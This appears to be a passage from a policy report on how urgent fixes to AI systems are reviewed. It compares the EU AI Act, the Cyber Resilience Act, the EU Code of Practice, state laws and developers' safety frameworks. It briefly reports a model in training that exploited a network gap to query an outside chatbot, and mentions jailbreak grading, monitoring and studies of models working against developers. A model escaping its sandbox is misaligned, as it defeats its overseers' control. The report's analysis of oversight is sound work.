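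Re-certification on this scale makes sense for an aircraft that can kill everyone on board, especially when airlines have others to fly in the meantime, but it would be excessive for most fixes to a chatbot. In June 2019, a test of a single computer failure found a problem that Boeing's repair hadn't dealt with, and that test took far less than 20 months. An AI developer could run a similar kind of test without adopting the whole procedure.

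### What reviewers need to do the job

The FAA's engineers had the legal power to stop the Boeing 737 MAX in 2016, but they couldn't question a change they hadn't heard about. Reviewers of an AI fix shouldn't have to depend on the developer's summary. The developer could give them an automatic comparison of the system before and after the fix, covering the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and their thresholds, the routing rules and the tools. If an engineer changed two lines of the prompt and mentioned only one, the comparison would show both.

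The reviewers also need to use the fixed system as customers will. A copy with the same prompt and tools is enough for many tests, but finding out why a guardrail fails may require a version of the model without refusals, or the classifier's score for each request. If the fix is a fine-tune, reviewers should also see the training data, though they will learn more from the model's answers. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start almost immediately. The developer should arrange access and confidentiality agreements for anyone else before an emergency.

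How much time reviewers need depends on the fix. For a stricter filter threshold, they might need an hour to run the old test set and see which harmless requests the filter now blocks. For a new line in the prompt, they might spend an afternoon checking the answers most likely to change. Reviewing a fine-tune could take days. Giving reviewers less time for the same work is dangerous, as when the firm checking the Florida International University bridge lowered its price and shortened its schedule. If reviewers have only three hours, they should say which questions they can answer in that time and which they are leaving open, so that nobody mistakes a short check for a full one.

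Good reviewers who can't delay a release can still be overruled, as OpenAI's expert testers were over the GPT-4o update. But a reviewer who can block a release, and isn't blamed for delays, may hold up fixes that people urgently need. A developer could therefore let the reviewer hold a fix for a short period, perhaps 12 hours, which ends automatically unless the reviewer names a specific fault or a test that the fix has failed. If a bad fix could kill people, the developer should release the fix only after the reviewer approves it, and should restrict the faulty system until then.

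## Which fixes trigger new review under current law

The US government used export controls, not an AI safety law, to hold back the repaired Claude Fable 5. Laws that do cover changes to AI systems mostly base their requirements on whether a change is large enough to make the system a new one, and they set different thresholds for this.

They also differ in what a developer must do once a change meets the threshold. Under disclosure, the developer publishes or reports something about the change. In a self-assessment, the developer checks the changed system against the legal requirements and keeps the evidence. In an outside audit, an independent firm examines the developer's work, often long after the release. Prior approval is the only one of the four that requires the developer to wait for someone else's consent before releasing the change.

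### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The heaviest requirements in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product such as a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk in itself, but a company that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

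As CERRE explains, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on sale or in use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, so many changes could affect compliance with at least one of them.

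The definition contains nothing about urgency or motive, and it covers any change that affects compliance, whether the change improves or worsens it. Suppose a developer retrains a hiring tool to stop it from marking down applicants over 50. The repair improves compliance, so on a literal reading it is a substantial modification, just as a change that introduced the bias would be. CERRE calls the definition "direction-neutral", although the example CERRE gives is a change that takes a system out of the high-risk category.

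The European Union (2024) set out the consequence in Article 43(4). After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the customer who already has it simply goes on using it. (Changes that the provider planned at the first assessment are exempt.)

For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out any new conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The same retraining could lead to a self-assessment for a hiring tool but outside re-certification for a device that reads chest scans.

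Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the correction is a substantial modification, the provider needs a new assessment before releasing it, but can disable the system straight away. The Act therefore favours restricting the system while a large repair is assessed.

Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system into use before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health. Police and civil protection services can start using a system before applying if there is an imminent threat to life, but they must stop if the authority refuses. A provider could perhaps ask for permission to release a repair this way, but it would be hard to persuade an authority within a few hours.

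A hurried fix can also destroy evidence. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to tell the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hamper later analysis of the cause. A provider that keeps an exact copy of the faulty version, including its prompt, filters and settings, can release a fix without losing the evidence.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

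The Commission must also publish guidelines on substantial modification, but *Article 96* (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026) sets no deadline for them. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a draft of these guidelines. The May 2026 draft that Duball (2026) describes in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* is about deciding whether a system is high-risk.

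### The Blue Guide's criteria and CERRE's list

Until those guidelines appear, the best clue to how officials will read the definition is the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, last revised in 2022. It isn't binding, but CERRE explains that the AI Act's concept of substantial modification draws on the same tradition. Under the Blue Guide, a changed product counts as a new one if it meets three criteria together:

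- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment didn't foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the changed product available or puts it into service.

The Blue Guide is more lenient than a literal reading of the AI Act, because a repair that only lowers an existing risk doesn't meet its criterion about hazards. The retrained hiring tool would probably count as the same product. The Blue Guide also lets companies treat software updates and repairs that don't affect compliance as maintenance. Even after a substantial modification, the maker doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change left unchanged, so the new assessment can be much smaller than the first.

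The hazard criterion is hard to apply to guardrails because tightening a guardrail usually lowers one risk and raises another. A system that listens to emergency calls and flags the life-threatening ones is a high-risk use under the AI Act. In an invented example, such a system handles 1,000 calls a day, of which 20 are life-threatening. It misses four of those and wrongly flags 50 other calls.

After a death, the developer lowers the cut-off. The system now misses one life-threatening call a day and wrongly flags 150 others. Three more people a day get an urgent response, but crews may rush to 100 more callers who don't need them, so someone having a heart attack may wait longer. Whether the overall risk has increased depends on how busy the ambulances are, which the developer can't learn from its test results.

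CERRE has proposed a list of change types for the Commission to use in its guidelines. It groups the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks into four layers:

- Changes to the model include fine-tuning, further training on human feedback, and training the model to forget something.
- Changes to the system around the model include new tools, new data sources, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.
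- Changes to safeguards include adjusted input or output filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds.
- Organisational changes include new arrangements for human oversight and for monitoring the system after sale.

The list includes a stricter classifier threshold, fix (a), and a safety fine-tune, fix (c), almost by name. A new line in the system prompt, fix (b), is harder to place. A line telling the model to refuse something rarely unlocks a new capability, but it may be a guardrail and so belong with the safeguards. None of these changes is automatically a substantial modification. Developers can use the list to see where to look for effects on compliance. CERRE suggests adding examples of changes that do and don't qualify as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

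Two of CERRE's examples involve a hiring tool. In one, a personnel department uses a vendor-provided setting to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The code and training data are unchanged, but the tool's risks may have changed. In the other, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which is fix (d). Whether that is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it.

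Even a staged release can raise the question of new review, because it gives real users an unassessed version. CERRE notes that this might count as either development work or deployment of the modified system. The Act exempts development before release but not testing in real-world conditions. It allows such testing for high-risk systems, but requires a plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A developer could hardly arrange all that during an emergency, so the guidelines need to specify how the Act treats a cautious release to 1% of users.

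### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes much closer to exempting urgent fixes. It sets security requirements for hardware and software products, and most of it applies from December 2027. Much like the AI Act, it defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) at the start of the Cyber Resilience Act, an update meant to reduce cybersecurity risk isn't a substantial modification if the product's intended purpose stays the same. This holds even if the update changes how the product works, provided its only aim is to reduce that risk. The FDA's exemption for security patches to medical devices is narrower because it excludes patches that affect what the device does for patients.

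Makers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, supply security updates separately from new features. This separation makes it harder to hide a redesign in a patch. Since September 2026, makers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. For most products, the maker assesses compliance itself, and no authority approves a patch before release.

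CERRE summarises draft Commission guidance on distinguishing substantial software updates from routine ones. The factors include whether an update opens new routes for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes how likely or damaging known attacks are. An engineer could assess these in an hour. CERRE considers the method useful for the AI Act too, but not the thresholds, because the Act covers many more kinds of harm.

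The security exemption would help with only some AI fixes, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers devices, downloadable software and the remote computing they depend on. It probably covers a chatbot's phone app and possibly the model behind it, but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website.

Many faults in AI systems also aren't cybersecurity faults. A model's tendency to flatter its users, for example, doesn't make it easier to break into. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent clearly were cybersecurity faults. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon is harder to classify, because it defeats one of the product's defences but mainly endangers people who aren't using the product.

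### General-purpose models and the EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, whatever their customers use the models for. They can meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to recall models.

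The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and another whenever certain conditions arise. Between full assessments, the developer runs quicker checks, such as automated tests, at points it has chosen in advance. The developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. The chapter covers models rather than whole systems, but developers should account for the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

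Each model has a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include further training, access to new tools and serious incidents. The update requires a full risk assessment.

After an incident or a new discovery, the developer must finish the update within a reasonable time. But if the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish both the assessment and the update before releasing the change.

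Suppose a report relies on a classifier that blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and someone finds a jailbreak that cuts this to 60%. The discovery undermines the report, so the developer has to update it within a reasonable time. That evening the developer lowers the classifier's cut-off, and the rate recovers to 98%. The stricter setting strengthens the case for safety, so the developer can apparently release it at once and update the report afterwards.

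A safety fine-tune is less straightforward because it might close the jailbreak but weaken other refusals, as happened in Barmina and colleagues' experiment. A developer that knows of such results can't easily claim to have no reason for concern, and should probably complete the assessment before release.

This rule is sensible because it depends on how a change affects the argument for safety, however small the change looks. But the developer decides whether it has reasonable grounds for concern, so a team that saw no design problem, as happened at Flixborough, would release its fix without an assessment.

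The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as part of a full assessment. The developer can skip this for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. Roughly, this means that the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick tests relevant to that risk, and no known difference between the two would be likely to increase the risk.

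Most urgent fixes start from a model that the developer has already assessed, so many fixed models would qualify for the exception. The exception is reasonable for a stricter filter but harder to justify for a fine-tune, whose side effects are often unknown at first. A developer that has run few tests will know of few differences between the original and fixed models, and could qualify partly because it tested so little.

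A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. Such a search takes too long in an emergency, and the Code has no faster route for urgent changes. In some circumstances a developer can send its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends a shorter version, but it can't delay the assessment itself. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a change before release, so the Code mainly requires developers to assess their own models and report to a regulator, with outside evaluation in some cases.

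### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

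Under SB 53, the report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to use outside evaluators for each release, and nobody has to approve the model. The law has no emergency exemption, but developers have little need for one because they can publish the report when they release the fix.

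New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes the same approach from January 2027. It requires disclosure but not prior approval, and it has no special route for urgent fixes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in both laws, and its most notable addition is a mandatory outside audit.

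The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must also assess the developer's internal controls.

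An audit like this examines the developer's procedures, usually long after any particular fix. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model on 10 February 2028 to close a jailbreak and receives its next audit report on 15 January 2029. It then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The public might learn a year after the release that the developer should have treated the fine-tune as a substantial modification. That finding could improve later decisions, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a fault in the fine-tune.

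Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois Act doesn't define a "substantial" modification. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, as in California. Two companies could therefore make the same fine-tune, and only one would have to publish a report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so a company could apparently loosen its test during an emergency and justify the change afterwards.

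Under this wording, changes outside the weights are also less likely to trigger new review. A frontier model is a trained model, which usually isn't taken to include a system prompt or a separate classifier. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier, it was probably not deploying a substantially modified model under SB 53, even though the classifier was central to the fix. A developer's framework could count such changes as modifications, but the wording of these laws doesn't clearly require it to.

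Incident reporting rules are the nearest thing to an emergency provision in these laws. Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois and New York both require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois also requires them to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline comes with a requirement that anyone check the fix.

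### The four fixes compared

The table applies each test to a fix for an unexpected fault, assuming that the law covers the system and that the original developer makes the change. "Silent" means the text doesn't mention such changes, and "disputed" means a lawyer could reasonably argue either way.

| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Blue Guide | Cyber Resilience Act | EU Code of Practice | California, New York, Illinois |
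|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stricter threshold | Disputed | Disputed: one risk falls, another may rise | No, if it only reduces security risk | Probably no | Silent; probably no |
| (b) New line in the prompt | Disputed | Disputed | No, if it only reduces security risk | Probably no, unless it weakens the case for safety | Silent; probably no |
| (c) Safety fine-tune | Probably yes | Disputed: depends on side effects | Disputed | Disputed: depends on side effects | Disputed: the developer sets the test |
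| (d) Different model | Probably yes | Probably yes | Disputed | Yes for a new model; no for one already assessed | Yes for a new model; no for one already reported |
| Duty if the answer is yes | New assessment, usually by the provider | New assessment as a new product | New assessment, usually by the maker | Full self-assessment, sometimes with outside evaluators | Public report; Illinois adds a yearly outside audit |
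| Emergency provision | An authority can allow use before assessment | None | Exempts updates that reduce security risk | None | None for fixes |

None of the laws compared here requires the developer of an ordinary chatbot to get outside approval before releasing a fix. The AI Act can require an outside body's approval, but only for some high-risk systems.

Many of the harms that prompt urgent fixes also fall outside these laws. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages suicidal users one at a time doesn't reach that threshold, nor does an image tool that undresses people in photographs. The Code focuses on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A developer could fix a self-harm fault badly without triggering any of the tests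 in the table.

### How the tests affect what developers repair

Developers know about these tests when they choose a fix. If a thorough repair triggers a new assessment and a superficial one doesn't, some will choose the superficial one.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects five qualified applicants a day. Changing a threshold would immediately cut this to three a day and needs no assessment. Retraining would end the fault but requires a 60-day assessment. The best course is to change the threshold now and release the retrained model after 60 days, though the tool would wrongly reject 180 people in the meantime. A developer that wants to avoid the assessment might never retrain, and the tool would then wrongly reject 1,095 people a year.

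The AI Act creates a stronger version of this incentive for older systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover operators of systems already in use before the new dates only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can therefore stay outside those rules. If the developer redesigns the system in 2028 to fix a fault, all of the high-risk requirements could then apply, whereas a small patch or no repair at all would avoid them.

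A loose test has the opposite problem, because a company can redesign a system through a series of changes that each look like maintenance. Suppose an update is allowed to increase wrongful rejections of older applicants by up to 0.5 percentage points without a new assessment. Ten updates that each add 0.4 points would all pass, even though together they would add four points. If every update were compared with the version originally assessed, the second would require a new assessment because the total increase would be 0.8 points.

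CERRE recommends that routine updates generally not count as substantial modifications, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. It suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, but warns that this would create more work for companies. CERRE's members include companies that would have to do this work, so its suggestion of a check perhaps deserves more weight than its concern about the burden.

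Exempting fixes that reduce risk, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for security updates, would remove much of the reason to delay a good repair. It would also rely heavily on the developer's own view of what its fix does. An exemption based on a fix's purpose would have covered the Therac-25's switch repair.

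## Developers' own rules and proposed release controls

The law leaves most urgent fixes to the developer, so who checks them usually depends on the developer's own rules. The largest companies have published policies for severe risks, which set out when they will test a model and what they will do if it proves dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea of such policies to 2023 and notes that developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

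Companies wrote these policies mainly for new models, so an engineer who urgently wants to change a guardrail first has to work out whether the policy applies.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The current edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise it, but no revised edition seems to have appeared by the end of November.

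The framework applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. For example, it covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". It also covers a small update that turns out to be much more capable than expected. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

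These triggers mostly concern greater capability, whereas an urgent fix is more likely to go wrong by weakening a safeguard. A fine-tune that weakens other refusals, as in Barmina and colleagues' experiment, doesn't make the model more capable, so capability tests wouldn't detect the problem. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but its framework doesn't require anyone to look for that evidence after each fix.

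OpenAI's framework has a "fast-track" clause that lets staff ask the Safety Advisory Group to handle a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly. The group's chair then works with OpenAI's leadership on an immediate response. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether a fix must wait for the group's opinion. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, so the group is a weak check on a fix that leadership wants to release. The board can reverse a decision, though probably not within hours.

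OpenAI uses outside testers only if it judges that a release warrants it and good testers are available. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes such testing as a protection against blind spots. A hurried team is especially likely to have blind spots, but will also have the most trouble finding a tester at short notice.

OpenAI sets a stricter rule for highly capable models in an appendix on security. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure, and staff must be able to restore the earlier state. Read literally, the rule covers a new line in a system prompt. But it appears in a list of defences against intruders, so OpenAI may apply it only to its servers and code. It also doesn't require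 approvers from outside the team making the change.

The appendix also suggests measuring how long OpenAI takes to patch a known jailbreak. This is useful, but a team judged only on speed has a reason to choose a crude filter. Also counting the harmless requests each patch blocks would reduce that incentive.

Many urgent fixes fall outside OpenAI's safety framework because it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The flattery that OpenAI tried to curb in April 2025 was far less harmful than that. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the same month. The company now addresses persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

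The framework's emergency clause fits the second position, releasing first and reviewing later, except that the review need not be independent. Critics object mainly to how little OpenAI commits to in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new edition's structure but argues that the edition "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

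### The dropped promise on fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments in the 2025 edition. He pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. For example, testers would train a model further on the relevant biology before measuring how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. This gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The 2025 edition mentions such fine-tuning only as something OpenAI might do if it planned to release a model's weights, and its list of changes doesn't mention the difference.

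Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, but complained that OpenAI hadn't been open about dropping the promise. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered him directly. The new edition suggests a rationale by calling for tests that match the access attackers are expected to have. Anyone can retrain published weights as they like, whereas OpenAI controls whether and how customers fine-tune a model on its servers. The new edition still requires testing a version that almost never refuses. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for misuse and tested the result.

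Adler's criticism has limited relevance to urgent fixes. OpenAI's old promise was about training a model to be as dangerous as possible to measure the danger. Restoring that promise wouldn't oblige OpenAI to check how a safety fine-tune had changed the rest of the model's behaviour.

A footnote in the 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework covers fine-tuned versions of models that OpenAI has judged to be below its "High" capability level. These versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable. OpenAI has treated some of its main models, including GPT-5, as High in biology, so the footnote doesn't exempt fixes to those models. But the framework doesn't specifically require a new test for those fixes either.

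### OpenAI's incident plan and stage reviews

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It comes closer to covering an urgent fix, because OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. A safety fine-tune could get a quick test before release, but OpenAI doesn't promise one.

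California requires large developers to explain how they decide whether they have substantially modified a model. The governance framework never uses that phrase. The closest it comes is a list of reasons to update a model's report under EU rules, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. Readers can't tell from this list whether a particular fine-tune would lead to a new public report in California.

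OpenAI has a separate response plan for incidents. Staff assess how serious the incident is, contain it and look for the cause. They then work on a longer-term repair and hold a retrospective "if needed". The plan resembles the emergency procedure IT companies use. Making the retrospective compulsory would be a simple improvement. The framework allows OpenAI to consult outside experts but doesn't require it to.

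OpenAI has stricter rules for models it is still training. In its August 2026 announcement, it described a monitoring system that alerts staff if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't have to prove the danger is real before stopping the model.

An incident a month later suggests such a rule is hard to follow. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network defences to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. If the alarm was the most serious kind, they took about two hours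 longer than the rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers of the network. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but staff still have to decide to give that instruction.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover training rather than changes to products in use, so they wouldn't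 apply to a new filter or a line in a prompt, but they might apply to a safety fine-tune that used reinforcement learning if it counted as a frontier run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders also test the most capable models before public release.

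A released model has no further stage to enter, so a later fix doesn't trigger these reviews. After release, OpenAI relies on filters, monitoring and investigations of suspicious users. If a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even when nobody was harmed, and discloses the failure if it considers that possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. Like the first position, the stage reviews require approval before release, but the main reviewers work for OpenAI. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same document, adds that OpenAI expects its releases to slow because it now requires more evidence.

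### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies

The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly if it found that a model needed stronger protection than it could provide at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that were quicker to put in place but gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some answers, sending requests on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

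This was close to O'Brien and colleagues' deployment corrections and combined the second and third positions. Anthropic had chosen the kinds of response in advance and could act without an outsider's approval. The requirement for the same level of assurance was the weak point, because a team with a few hours can rarely show that a new measure is as good as one that took months to build.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies more than earlier versions on regular public reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. Outside experts review these reports in some circumstances. A report published every few months might cover an urgent fix, but too late to inform the decision to release it. Critics mainly object that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

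Under the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The company may consult outsiders, but they have no vote. After release, it can update the safeguards and the safety case as it learns more about the risks.

That provision could cover an urgent fix, and it fits the second position best. Its usefulness depends on how soon the company updates the safety case after changing a safeguard. Critics have accused Google of publishing safety documents slowly. They did so notably in 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public before publishing a report on its safety tests. Google said it had kept its public commitments.

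### A draft scale for grading jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 would return the next day, it added that it was drafting a common way to grade jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. The draft grades each jailbreak on four criteria:

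- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools can do.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can learn the technique.

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would score low on capability gain if Anthropic is right that eight other models could write the same exploit. A developer could check this within hours by giving other models the same task, so the test is practical in an emergency.

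Anthropic doesn't explain in its outline how to combine the four scores, and the choice of method could change the result. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5. A jailbreak that unlocks almost every hacking ability but takes great skill to find and use might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. One that anyone can copy from social media but that reveals nothing new might score 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both average 3, although the first could lead to a disaster and the second hardly matters. A sensible scale would give capability gain more weight than an average does.

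For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic doesn't specify what should happen in less extreme cases. It is also setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of important jailbreaks, and a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks.

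Immediate mitigation fits the second position, and agreeing the grades beforehand comes from the third. But the four criteria measure only the danger of leaving the fault in place. In the formula from the first section, they help a developer estimate *h*, the harm done per hour, but not *p*, the chance that the fix is faulty, or *H*, the harm a faulty fix would do. A severe jailbreak is a good reason to hurry, but its severity doesn't affect whether a fine-tune is safer than a stricter filter. The framework would be more useful if it also graded the risk of the proposed fix.

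In a related promise to the US government, Anthropic said that when it finds a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and share the new safeguards it builds so that they can test them independently. This comes closer to independent review of urgent fixes than anything in the companies' main policies. However, the promise doesn't specify whether testing will happen before or after release, and it gives the testers no power to stop a fix. The main objection to the scheme is that the developer grades its own failures, and a low grade saves it trouble. Officials who received the evidence as well as the grade could challenge a grade that seemed too low.

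### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The first result of his promise was OpenAI's agreements with four organisations in November.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives details of their terms:

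- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training.
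- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

None of these jobs includes holding back a release. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

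Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's evaluators also need to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, though they can ask for access to others. In an emergency, the engineer who knows what a fix might break could easily be missing from that list.

The main objection is that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman made the pledge. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The blogger also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For urgent fixes, that might be the most useful job. An evaluator could pick ten recent fixes and find out who approved each one, what they tested, and whether anyone checked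 it afterward.

The current agreements don't match any of the three positions, because the evaluators study training and testing rather than individual changes to a product. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. It may come closer to one of the positions, because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

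### Auditors in California and the White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI announced support for two California bills that would affect outside reviewers. It said SB 813 covers the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors.

In its early form in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers and their products. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. Critics objected mainly to that protection and to the risk that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient.

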